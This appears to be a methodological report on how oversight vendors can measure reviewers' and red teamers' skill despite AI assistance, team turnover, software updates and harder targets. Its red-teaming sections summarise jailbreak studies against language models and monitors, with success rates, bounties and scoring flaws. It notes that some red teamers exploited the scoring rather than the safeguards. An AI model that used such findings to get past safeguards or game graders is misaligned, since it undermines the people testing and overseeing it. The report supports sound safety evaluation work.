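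The novices appear to have kept more than half of the gain only because the division of work changed. In the last phase, three of the seven doctors performed only 14 to 25 examinations each, while two doctors with high detection rates did 51% of the group's examinations, up from 26% at the start. Weighting each doctor's final rate by their original share of the work gives a group detection rate of about 30%, slightly below the starting rate. The same adjustment barely changes the rate with AI, which becomes 38.8%.

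Pedersen and colleagues also found no lasting change with their own model, which allowed for differences between doctors but not between patients. The odds of finding a polyp were 1.03 times the original odds for the less experienced group (95% interval 0.79 to 1.34) and 0.93 times for the experienced group (0.76 to 1.12). Both results are compatible with small gains or losses. The less experienced doctors' final phase came an average of about 17 months after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss.

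The two colonoscopy studies may not conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that reliance may lower performance temporarily and that the effect disappears once the tool is removed. A vendor can check for this by testing reviewers on scattered cases without the tool and again during a longer period without it. If they do badly at first but recover within a week, they had probably become inattentive, not forgotten how to do the job.

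There is little other evidence in medicine. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched four databases up to August 2026 for work on AI and doctors' diagnoses. Sánchez found only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues, with direct evidence of how well doctors perform without AI after using it, although the Norwegian trial had come out in June.

### Graders and fact-checkers without their tools

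Few studies have tested over time how well AI-assisted reviewers perform without the AI. The closest to oversight work is *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), in which raters checked whether claims were true, with or without AI. Unassisted raters were right 75.1% of the time in the first wave and 82.7% in the third, when the same pool of raters had more practice. Showing raters evidence without a verdict had earlier been the most effective form of assistance, but by the third wave it produced no significant improvement.

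The rise of 7.6 points could have come from practice or from weaker raters leaving the pool, so it doesn't show that the AI taught anyone. It still illustrates why a manager can't measure a tool's help once and keep using the same figure. If the team in the example improves until it no longer needs the software, subtracting three points from its assisted score will understate its skill.

Shorter experiments disagree about whether people learn from AI, partly because they test different kinds of AI help. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people diagnosed 15 cancer cases with AI that showed them labelled examples, then continued without it. They got 87.7% of the later cases right, compared with 77.8% for people who had never had AI. A group whose AI had shown only highlighted nodules and an estimated chance of cancer scored 82.4%. The labelled examples seem to have taught people what to look for.

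In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people solved 12 fraction problems with or without AI, then three more without it. Those who had used AI solved fewer of the last three and skipped more. The AI could supply the answers, so people may have had less reason to work out the method.

Part of that gap may be a composition effect. The researchers excluded participants who couldn't solve basic fraction problems, but someone in the AI group could pass by submitting the AI's answer. The AI group may therefore have kept weak participants whom the researchers would have removed from the other group. An oversight team would make the same mistake if it let only half of its new reviewers use the tool during screening.

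People's own choices can also distort the comparison. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, while those who hadn't asked solved 3.86. Weaker players may have been more likely to ask. The scores of those who asked for help also overstated how well they would do alone, so assisted scores may be a poor basis for promoting reviewers.

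Random assignment avoids that problem, but the unassisted test must still measure whether people have become better at judging new cases. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that people who had used AI on a business problem kept some of their advantage after losing access. But the follow-up questions were about the same problem, so people could have done better on them just by remembering what the AI had said.

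Only a few experiments last longer than one session. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed people for four weeks. Talking to an AI raised their accuracy at spotting false news by 21%, but their unassisted accuracy was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start. The study had no group that went without AI for the whole four weeks, so harder items or fading interest could explain some of the decline.

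*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews much of this evidence and argues that none of it can replace a delayed test of people's ability to check claims. For an oversight team, this would mean testing reviewers on new cases several days after they last used the tool, along with colleagues who had never used it. Asking reviewers whether they have learned isn't enough. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), annotators with AI help felt they understood their task better, but were no faster and failed checks of their understanding about as often as those without it.

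### Each version is a new condition

AI tools change often, sometimes without notice. A new underlying model, a different prompt or a lower threshold for highlighting passages can change how much a tool helps, even if its name and appearance stay the same.

An update can also change which cases the tool gets wrong. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced readers were 82.3% accurate when the suggestion was right and 45.5% accurate when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The experimenters made far more of the suggestions wrong than a real product would, but the readers' mistakes clearly followed the errors in the suggestions.

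A tool can raise average accuracy while making reviewers much worse on particular cases. Suppose a team is right 80% of the time unassisted. With a tool, the team is right on 88% of the cases the tool gets right and 45% of the cases the tool gets wrong. If the tool is right 90% of the time, the team's accuracy rises to 0.9 × 88 + 0.1 × 45 = 83.7%. If an update makes the tool wrong about a harm it used to recognise, the team may start missing that harm too. The manager should report assisted accuracy separately for cases the current version gets right and cases it gets wrong.

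To measure an update, the manager can keep the old version running on a random share of cases for a few weeks. Suppose the ten-person team's software changes in the third quarter and the stayers' assisted accuracy rises from 83% to 85%:

| Third-quarter condition | Stayers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No software | 81% |
| Old version | 84% |
| New version | 85% |

The old version still adds three points and the new one adds four, which accounts for one point of the rise. The other point appears even without any software, so it comes from the stayers or their cases. If the old version hadn't been running alongside the new one, the manager couldn't have told whether the software had improved or these reviewers were now getting more out of it.

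Tool updates don't always matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that agents who got the support tool later, and so may have started with a newer version, gained about as much in their first month as earlier users had in theirs.

A tool's average effect can also change when the team changes. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report an experiment in which the online retailer Alibaba gave an AI assistant to randomly chosen support agents. Customers' ratings rose most for agents who had started with low ratings. The top fifth got lower ratings than before, and more of their customers came back with the same problem within three days. Replacing weak agents with strong ones would therefore reduce the assistant's average benefit, or even make it negative, without any change in the software.

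Ni and colleagues also distinguish between having access to a tool and using it, since agents could ignore its suggestions. If a reviewer opens the tool on 60% of the cases where it is available, and access adds three points overall, using it adds 3/0.6 = 5 points on the cases where the reviewer opens it. This assumes that an unopened tool makes no difference. If the gain from access later falls to two points, a manager should check how often reviewers open the tool before concluding that it has got worse.

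### When people refuse to work without it

Withholding a tool works only if people are willing to do the task without it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had this problem with software developers (METR, 2026). In its first experiment, in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools.

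In both experiments, developers described each task they planned to do, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. The second experiment included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and together they contributed more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
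| Second experiment, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers seem to have gone from working more slowly with AI to working faster with it, but METR considers the new results unreliable. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

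METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause, but pay and expectations changed at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

Random assignment couldn't correct this because developers had already chosen which tasks to submit. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of a developer's tasks and 50% on the other 40, an average of 26%. If the developer holds back half of the tasks with large savings, the average for the remaining 80 is 20%. The experiment would correctly measure the 20% saving on the submitted tasks but miss the 26% saving across all 100. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit of AI.

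Developers were also less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest ones, the finished tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was. The recorded times were also uncertain, because developers often did something else while an AI agent worked.

Oversight teams can avoid some of these problems because the vendor usually chooses the cases. The software should wait until a case is in a reviewer's queue before deciding at random whether to offer help. The manager should record every case that a reviewer skips or passes to a colleague. Paying by the hour removes a reason to avoid slow cases. The manager should also stop reviewers from opening a chatbot in another window, as the contractors who reportedly lost their OpenAI work for using AI did. Otherwise, the unassisted score will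 be too high and the tool will seem to help less than it does.

METR asked people to give up AI for half of their tasks, which may have been too much. Withholding a tool on one case in ten would be easier to accept, but for the same total number of cases, the standard error of the tool's estimated effect would be about two-thirds larger than with an even split. The manager would need to run the test for nearly three times as long to get the same precision.

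METR is also considering shorter experiments with higher pay, fixed tasks that developers can't choose, and assigning each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI. The last option prevents people from withholding individual tasks from the study, but it may drive away even more developers who depend on AI.

Reviewers could also give a verdict before seeing the tool's suggestion, then have a chance to change it. This yields an unassisted and an assisted judgement on the same case, and nobody has to finish the job without help. But committing to an answer may make reviewers think harder or defend their first choice, so the result may not apply to a team that sees the suggestion from the start. A vendor could try both methods on randomly chosen cases before deciding which to use.

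## Measuring red teams against changing targets

Progress is harder to measure for red teamers than for reviewers, who can judge the same saved conversation in January and again in June. Developers use red teamers' findings to strengthen the model, so the next version is often harder to break. A team that has improved may therefore succeed less often than before.

Suppose a red team gets a model to break its rules on 40% of tasks in spring, and gets the model's successor to do so on 25% in autumn. The team may have lost its best people, or it may have improved slightly but faced a much more resistant model. Either could explain the drop, because the success rate depends on both the team's skill and the model's resistance.

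### Tester skill and target resistance

The model that examination boards use for severity also works here, with an attacker and a defender in place of an essay and a grader:

log-odds of success = tester skill − target resistance

A tester whose skill equals the target's resistance succeeds half the time, and one who falls short by 2 units succeeds 12% of the time.

Only the gap between the two terms matters, as with reviewers' skill and the difficulty of their cases, so the scale has no natural zero. *MathDuels* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models write and solve maths problems, fixes one reference model's rating so that scores from different runs can be compared. A red team's manager could do the same by choosing one model as the reference and keeping a copy of it.

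The manager can attribute a change in the success rate to the testers' skill only if the target stays the same, and to the target's resistance only if the testers stay the same. Both readings also require the same tasks, rules, time limit, pay, number of attempts and definition of success. Kaur (2026) similarly points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that rates of harmful output can change with the testing procedure or the scoring rule even when the model stays the same.

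FAR.AI, a research organisation, followed this principle in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It tested four leading models under identical conditions to estimate what an attacker would have to spend to break each one. The testers broke two models for under $300 each and did not break the other two. These results help compare the models, but they can't show whether the testers were better than last year's.

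### One pool of testers, two versions of a model

In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to keep following a developer's instructions when a user's message contradicts them. They paid 127 remote workers to attack the original model, the trained version, and the trained version with a monitor that checked its answers.

| Target | Tasks | Attempts per task | Success rate | Log-odds |
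|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 271 | 33 | 36.2% | −0.57 |
| Hardened model | 265 | 52 | 11.7% | −2.02 |
| Hardened model with monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% | −2.57 |

The same pool of people attacked all three targets, so tester skill should be about the same in each row. The fall from 36.2% to 11.7% then means training raised the model's resistance by about 1.45 units, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.0 to 1.9 if the tasks were independent. The monitor seems to add another 0.55 units, but this estimate is based on only about 31 successes without it and 19 with it, so chance could explain the difference.

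The percentages refer to tasks, and each task allowed many attempts. Individual attempts succeeded 1.5% of the time against the original model and 0.4% against the hardened one. A success meant the model broke an instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret or including a particular word in every answer. A short program checks this for each task, which keeps the scoring consistent. Some successes, such as getting the model to leave out a required word, are harmless, so 36.2% is not a rate of dangerous output.

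Each person's ten assignments were all different types of task, so nobody attacked the same type on both models. This kept people from reusing an attack that had just worked, but the comparison between the models is fair only if each got a similar mix of people and tasks. The results also cover only 804 tasks, though 127 people would have produced 1,270 if each had completed all ten. If people tended to abandon tasks they were failing, the success rates are too high, probably most of all for the hardened model.

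The incentives also differed, even though the pay rules were the same. Guo and colleagues put $30 into a bounty for each person assigned to a given task type on a given system, and the people who succeeded shared it. At the average success rates, each success earned about $83 against the original model and $256 against the hardened one. The higher reward may have made people try harder against the hardened model, which would fit the larger number of attempts, though they may also have made fewer attempts on the original model because they stopped once they had succeeded. If they did try harder, 1.45 units understates how much the training helped.

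### A better team with a lower score

If a new team attacks the hardened model a year later under the same rules and succeeds on 20% of tasks, its log-odds are −1.39, compared with −2.02 for the first team, so the new team is about 0.63 units more skilled. Adding 0.63 to the first team's log-odds on the original model gives about 0.07, so the new team would be expected to succeed on roughly 52% of tasks against that model.

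| | Original model | Hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| First team | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Later team | 52% (predicted) | 20% |

If a manager saw only the first team's 36.2% on the original model and the later team's 20% on the hardened one, they would conclude that red teaming had got much worse.

These estimates are rough. If the later team also attempted 265 tasks, the 95% interval for its gain in skill would run from about 0.15 to 1.1 units, and the predicted 52% could be anywhere from 38% to 65%.

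The prediction also assumes that one number can describe a tester's skill. Chess ratings depend on the same assumption, and *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) found that many game datasets deviated significantly from it. A player may do well against one style of opponent and badly against another.

Resistance may not be a single number either. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted related statistical models to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Explaining most of the differences between the language models took three factors: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. A red team with enough data should therefore estimate skill separately for each broad type of task.

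### Attempts and scoring

If each attempt on a task has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This chance is 28% for 33 attempts and 41% for 52. The difference is 0.56 log-odds units, almost as large as the later team's gain in the example, even though the testers and the target are the same. A longer time limit could have the same effect.

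Published comparisons contain this mistake. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. The first method counted as successful if the best of its 392 responses passed, while the second had only one response.

Errors in scoring can also create a difference between two equally resistant models:

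measured rate = true rate × share of real successes accepted + (1 − true rate) × share of failures accepted

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half the attacks on each of two models truly succeed, and the judge classifies 80% of the results from each model correctly. Suppose the judge counts 76% of real successes and 16% of failures as successes for one model, and 90% and 30% for the other. The measured success rates are then 46% and 60%. A manager should therefore have experts recheck a sample of both successes and failures for every new target, since a judge can go from undercounting successes to overcounting them while its overall accuracy stays the same.

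Some tasks may not be worth counting. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten requests about political activities from a published set of supposedly forbidden requests. Answering would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy in only one case, while seven requests were borderline and two were harmless. Dropping such requests from only the second of two rounds of testing would change the success rate, so the manager should drop them from both.

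### Who is in the pool

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), an early Anthropic study, 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes and four types. About 15% of the workers made about 80% of the attacks, so the overall rate could change if a few busy people joined or left.

The researchers assigned workers to models at random and didn't tell them which model they were attacking. They then fitted an equation with a separate term for each worker and terms for the model's size and type. Some workers were much more effective than others, but the main conclusions about the models held up after this adjustment. A manager could use the workers' terms in the same equation to compare people. This kind of equation pulls the estimates for people with few attacks towards the average, so a newcomer with three lucky successes won't automatically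 top the ranking.

Raw counts can also reward repetition. Ganguli and colleagues paid most workers for each set of five conversations, and some workers reused one template with small changes to finish more sets. Suppose a tester tries ten different ideas and three work, for a success rate of 30%. If the tester then submits 40 near-copies of one that worked, and they all succeed, the rate rises to 43 out of 50, or 86%. The team still knows about only three faults, so an idea and its near-copies should count once.

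Reviewers also disagreed about what counted as a success. When they rated a sample of the attacks on a five-point scale, their agreement, measured with a version of kappa, was only 0.32. Agreement rose to 0.49 when the scale was reduced to yes or no. The findings also depended on the measure. The workers' own ratings of success showed no clear trend with model size, but by an automated harmfulness score, the models Anthropic had trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger.

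Open calls bring in people with very different levels of experience. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic exercise that offered up to $15,000 for breaking a set of safeguards. From 800 applications, the company invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. They ranged from newcomers to full-time bug hunters, and most had some experience attacking language models.

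Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that these people spent 4,720 hours on the work, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, or 18 to 41 hours per active person. If a second open call attracted more professionals, or if more newcomers gave up early, the success rate could rise without anyone having learned anything. The organisers should record each person's experience and hours, and compare the results of people who took part in both rounds from one round to the next.

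### Expert effort across model generations

Governments have begun to report how long experts take to break successive AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. Experts took 10 minutes to find an attack on the first system that worked on a wide range of requests about biological misuse, and more than seven hours to find one on the second. A government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called this a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations.

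The safeguards probably did improve, but the figure of 40 is uncertain. The AI Security Institute doesn't say whether the same people attacked both systems. The figure understates the improvement if the second test had more skilled testers, or the same ones with six more months of practice, and overstates it if the second test had weaker testers. With only one time for each system, nobody can tell how much the result depends on who did the test.

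The first system was broken through a weakness that was already public, while the second required a new attack. Part of the difference therefore reflects the extra work of inventing an attack rather than looking one up. The two systems may also have come from different developers, and the Institute found that even very recent models varied widely in how long they took to break.

A manager can't assume that a newer target is harder, either. The Institute found almost no relationship between how capable models were and how well they resisted attacks, and it attributes strong safeguards mostly to the effort developers put into them.

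### Time, severity and new faults

Time to the first finding is useful when nearly every tester eventually succeeds, because success rates near 100% leave little room for improvement. But the average has to account for testers who never succeed. Suppose ten testers have four hours each. Eight succeed against the old model and two against the new one, with an average time of one hour in each case. The averages are the same even though the new model is clearly harder. The manager should report how many testers had succeeded by the end of each hour, and record those who never succeeded as taking more than four hours.

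One serious fault can matter more than dozens of trivial ones, so severity needs to be measured on a scale that doesn't change between rounds. In the Anthropic exercise, nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. No report contained more than five answers with detail similar to the unprotected model's. Sharma and colleagues also concluded that the most successful red teamers had mainly exploited the scoring rather than weaknesses in the safeguards, so an expert still needs to read any output that gets a high severity score.

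Counting new kinds of fault rewards variety, but the count depends on who is on the team. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people who had faced prejudice in South Korea for attending universities outside Seoul, and who drew on that experience to find biased output. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. A team that recruits such people may report more faults, and more severe ones, without any existing member having improved. New faults also become scarcer as the list of known ones grows, so a falling count doesn't prove that a team is getting worse.

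Overlap between two teams can help, because it gives an estimate of how many faults there were to find. Ecologists use the same method to count animals that they catch, mark and release. If two teams work independently and every fault is equally easy to find:

estimated total faults = (Team A's faults × Team B's faults) / faults in common

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Team A's faults | 30 | 15 |
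| Team B's faults | 24 | 12 |
| Faults in common | 12 | 9 |
| Estimated total | 60 | 20 |
| Share of Team B's faults that Team A also found | 50% | 75% |

In this invented example, Team A found half as many faults in the new model but a larger share of those available. Counts this small could differ by chance. Real faults also vary in how easy they are to find, and both teams will tend to find the obvious ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. A team could look more thorough because a larger share of the new model's faults are obvious. The teams must not share findings during the test, and someone outside both teams should decide which reports describe the same fault.

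### Keeping an old model as a target

The most direct way to keep resistance constant is to save an old model, along with its settings, filters and monitors, and have the team attack it in every round. If the model runs on someone else's servers, the owner might change it without notice. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that their method could detect a changed model from its answers to benchmark questions, so asking the model a short set of fixed questions before each round could help detect changes.

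An old target can also make differences between teams easier to measure. Kaur points out that a test on which safe and unsafe models fail equally often gives no evidence about which kind of model was tested. Likewise, a target that every team breaks, or that no team breaks, can't be used to tell which team is better. On the original GPT-5-Mini, a gain of 0.63 units raises the success rate from 36% to about 52%, and each team needs about 80 tasks for that difference to be twice its standard error. On a target that the first team breaks only 1% of the time, the same gain raises the rate to 1.9%, and each team would need about 1,500 tasks to reach the same threshold.

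Skill at breaking old systems may not carry over to new ones. The later team in the example can test this by also attacking the original model. If it succeeds on about 52% of tasks, the prediction was right and the team's extra skill seems to be general. If it succeeds on only about 36%, the team has probably learned something specific to the hardened model. The team would need far more than 265 tasks per model to tell these outcomes apart reliably.

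A result well above 52% would also be suspicious because people publish ways to break old models, which can make a retained model easier to attack even though its software is frozen. A developer can reduce this problem by keeping a version that it never released, since outsiders can't study it directly. Weaknesses that it shares with released models may still become public, though. As with anchor cases, each round should use new tasks of the same types.

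No single old model will stay useful forever. When the developer introduces a new reference model, the team should attack both it and the old one for at least one round. This links the scores on the two models, just as shared cases link graders. If the developer mainly wants to know whether the team can break next month's model, results on the newest reference model should count for more.

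## Designing a study that separates the causes

The manager of the ten-person team could separate the causes of its four-point rise only because, before the second quarter began, someone had saved cases from the first quarter, recorded who joined and who left, and set the software to switch off on randomly chosen cases. A vendor that keeps only a team's average score can't reconstruct any of this later.

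### Setting up the measurements

| Step | What it separates | What the manager still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the person, start date, case category, guideline version and tool version for every judgement | Changes in people's scores from changes in who is on the team | Everyone applies the categories the same way each quarter |
| 2. Assign cases at random within each category | Differences between reviewers from differences between their cases | Reviewers don't skip or swap cases |
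| 3. Plant anchor cases, and switch the software off on some cases | Learning, harder cases and help from software | The answers haven't leaked, and reviewers' standards haven't moved |
| 4. Give some cases to several reviewers | Severity from the quality of the work | The reviewers who link two quarters haven't all drifted together |
| 5. Test joiners on entry and leavers before they go | Recruits' ability from what the team taught them, and weak leavers from people who had stopped trying | The entry test measures the skills the job needs, and leavers take their last test seriously |
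| 6. Introduce new tools or training to randomly ordered groups at different dates | The effect of the tool or course from everything else that changed at the time | Nobody changes before their turn, and trained reviewers don't teach the others |

The records have to come first because the other steps depend on them. Each person needs one permanent identifier. Otherwise, someone who leaves in March and returns in June under a new account will count as a leaver and then as a joiner.

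Assigning cases at random matters because managers tend to send difficult cases to their best people, which lowers those people's scores. Teams with specialists can still assign cases at random, for example by drawing lots among the three members qualified to judge medical advice.

For the fourth step, Zhang and Esposito recommend giving a fraction of every batch to two reviewers and having at least one reviewer work on every batch. One such reviewer isn't enough on a team that loses 40% of its members in a quarter. If three people take on the role and their chances of leaving are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one will still be there the next quarter. The manager could instead link the quarters with more shared cases, but Uto warns that reusing tasks makes their content more likely to leak. Using more shared reviewers avoids that risk but gives those people more work.

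Many reviewers leave without notice, so a formal exit test will miss them. The manager can instead use the known-answer cases from each person's last two weeks. If a leaver scored 84% for months but 70% at the end, a higher score after they are replaced is weak evidence of the replacement's skill, because the leaver's last two weeks were unusually bad.

### Choosing whom to follow

A manager can test all ten members of a small team every quarter. A vendor with a thousand reviewers may want to test only some of them, and survey researchers have four main ways of choosing:

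| Design | Who takes the tests | What it measures well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated cross-sections | A new random sample of current reviewers each quarter | The team's average | Doesn't show how individuals change |
| Fixed panel | The same people every quarter | Individual change | Shrinks as people leave, and omits joiners |
| Rotating panel | Each person for a set number of quarters, with new people replacing those who finish | The average and short-term individual change | Follows nobody for long |
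| Panel with fresh recruits | The same people, plus a new random sample in later quarters | Long-term individual change, and whether the panel still resembles the team | Costs the most |

Following the same people makes a change easier to detect, because a reviewer who is better than average in one quarter is usually better than average in the next. If each quarter's sample is the same size:

variance of the change = variance with new people each time × (1 − share kept × r)

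Here r is the correlation between a person's scores in the two quarters. *On reuse of clusters in repeated studies* (Kolenikov and Angeles, 2005) derives a similar reduction in sampling error for surveys that return to the same sampling clusters. If reviewers' true accuracy has a standard deviation of 4.5 points and each judges 100 cases, r is about 0.58. A rotating panel that keeps three-quarters of its members would have a standard error about 25% smaller than a fresh sample.

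Lipps (2021) warns in *Panel surveys* that panels are more expensive than repeated cross-sections and may take at least three rounds to produce usable data, which means half a year for a team with quarterly tests.

### What labour-force surveys show about repeated testing

People can answer differently simply because they have been in a survey panel longer. The US Current Population Survey, the source of the official unemployment rate, interviews each household for four months, leaves it alone for eight, then interviews it for four more. In any month, the survey includes eight groups at different stages, each of which should represent the whole country.

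*The Evolution of Rotation Group Bias* (Krueger, Mas and Niu, 2014) found that the measured unemployment rate differed between people in their first interview and people in later ones. In the first half of 2014, it was 7.5% among people in their first interview and 6.1% among people in their eighth, while the official rate was 6.5%. *Measuring Labor-Force Participation and the Incidence and Duration of Unemployment* (Ahn and Hamilton, 2019) found a similar gap over a longer period, with averages of 6.7% and 5.8% between 2001 and 2020.

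Part of the gap is a composition effect. The gap jumped after the survey was redesigned in 1994, when non-response also rose. Krueger and colleagues calculate that non-response could account for up to 45% of the jump. Among households that completed all eight interviews, the gap grew only slightly. Ahn and Hamilton found that people missing from the survey were more likely than others to be unemployed.

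The answers also changed. After the redesign, people who had been through several interviews became less likely to say they were looking for work, even if they had only just lost a job. Ahn and Hamilton think people feel some stigma about being unemployed and engage less with each interview. Krueger and colleagues found no such gap in Canada's survey and only a modest one in the UK's, so it isn't inevitable.

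Someone who followed a single group of Americans through all eight interviews would therefore tend to see unemployment fall even if the job market hadn't changed. Reviewers who take the same kind of test for the eighth time may likewise have learned to recognise it or stopped caring about it. A rotating panel can reveal this if the vendor chooses its members at random from current staff, because the manager can then compare people with the same tenure who have taken different numbers of tests.

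The check is much weaker without new recruits. By 2024, some members of an Austrian panel of voters had completed 23 rounds of questions. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024* had no independent sample to compare them with, so the researchers looked at whether the quality of members' answers varied with the number of rounds completed. But people who answer 23 questionnaires were probably conscientious from the start.

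A rotating panel can still measure changes over time if its mix of new and experienced members stays the same and the effect of repeated testing is constant. Krueger and colleagues note that the effect must also be additive. If repeated testing always adds two points to the score, they cancel when the manager subtracts one quarter's score from another's. If it instead removes a tenth of people's errors, a real fall in the error rate from 20% to 10% will look like a fall from 18% to 9%, so the manager will miss one point of the improvement.

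Rotation also doesn't ensure that people take part. ONS, the UK's statistics office, reports an overall response rate of 21.1% for its rotating labour-force survey in April to June 2025. Vendors have an advantage here because their reviewers judge planted cases as part of their job.

### Introducing tools and training in stages

The ten-person team's software could be switched on or off for each case, so every reviewer's work with it could be compared with their own work without it. METR notes that assigning each person to work only with or only without a tool gives less power to detect its effect. But a training course can't be switched off once a reviewer has taken it, so the manager can instead vary when each person takes it.

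*The stepped wedge cluster randomised trial* describes the usual design. Every group starts without the new course or tool, then the groups get it one after another in random order until all have it. This suits a vendor that can train only a few people at a time and doesn't want to deny anyone a useful course.

The study must compare trained and untrained groups within the same quarter. *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples* explains that untrained scores come, on average, from earlier dates than trained ones. If cases get easier during the study, comparing all trained scores with all untrained ones will make the course look more effective than it is.

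With only a few groups, chance may put the strongest people first. Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues say in *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?* (2015) that matching can help. The manager of a ten-person team could pair people with similar entry scores and toss a coin to decide which member of each pair takes the course first.

### A fault in the standard regression

The usual way to analyse such data is a regression with a separate level for each group, a separate effect for each quarter and a single number for the effect of the course. It can go badly wrong if the effect changes over time. Suppose a course adds one point in the first quarter after people take it and three points in the second, and nothing else changes:

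| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, trained before quarter 2 | 80% | 81% | 83% |
| Group B, trained before quarter 3 | 80% | 80% | 81% |

The regression estimates that the course has no effect. Goodman-Bacon (2018) showed why in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing*. The estimate averages two comparisons. From quarter 1 to quarter 2, Group A gains one point more than Group B, which correctly measures the course's effect. From quarter 2 to quarter 3, the regression compares Group B with Group A, which has already taken the course and is still improving because of it. Group B gains one point and Group A gains two, so this comparison gives −1, and the average is zero.

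If the course helps some groups more than others but each group's gain stays constant over time, the regression gives no group's true effect a negative weight. It still gives extra weight to groups that started the course near the middle of the study, so its estimate may not be the average the manager wanted.

De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille report in *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* that 26 of the 100 most cited papers in the *American Economic Review* from 2015 to 2019 used this type of regression. Goodman-Bacon reanalysed a study of US divorce reforms in which the regression estimated about three fewer suicides per million women, but the average effect after the reforms was closer to five fewer.

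Medical researchers often use a similar model for stepped wedge trials. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, worked out how much weight it gives to the effect at each length of time since the start. The weights depend on φ, the share of the variation between groups' average scores in a quarter that reflects lasting differences between the groups. With four groups, five quarters and φ = 0.5, their formula gives:

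estimate = 0.90 × first quarter's effect + 0.30 × second − 0.05 × third − 0.15 × fourth

Suppose the course adds nothing in the first quarter, one point in the second, two in the third and three in the fourth. Its average effect is 1.5 points, but the expected estimate is −0.25, so the manager would conclude that a useful course did slight harm. A φ of 0.5 is realistic for an oversight team, because groups of reviewers like those above, who differ by 4.5 points and judge 100 cases each, would have a φ of about 0.58.

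The remedy is to estimate a separate effect for each quarter since the course and then average them. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2025), in *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials when the treatment effect varies*, call this an exposure time indicator model. Economists have similar methods that compare each group only with groups still waiting for the course, and Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026) give a practical guide in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*. With either approach, the last group should wait as long as possible, because once it has taken the course, no untrained group remains for comparison.

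The effect can also depend on the calendar date rather than the time since the start. A course may take months to have its full effect, whereas an update to the AI software changes how much the course helps, and does so for everybody on the same day. Lee (2024), in *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary*, found that averaging over the wrong kind of time can give an estimate with the wrong sign. A manager should therefore keep the software version fixed during the study, or at least examine the effect separately for each group and quarter before averaging.

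### Getting more from a random order

When the order is truly random, the manager can get a more precise answer from the same data. For two groups, Roth and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs*, write the estimate as:

effect = gap after the course − β × gap before it

Suppose the group that goes first was two points ahead before the course and is five points ahead afterwards. Subtracting the whole earlier gap (β = 1) gives an effect of three points, and ignoring it (β = 0) gives five. Both methods are right on average across all possible random orders. But some of the earlier gap was luck, which won't carry over, so subtracting only part of it gives the most precise estimate. With a correlation of 0.58 between quarters and equally variable scores, the best β is about 0.58, and the estimated effect is 3.8 points.

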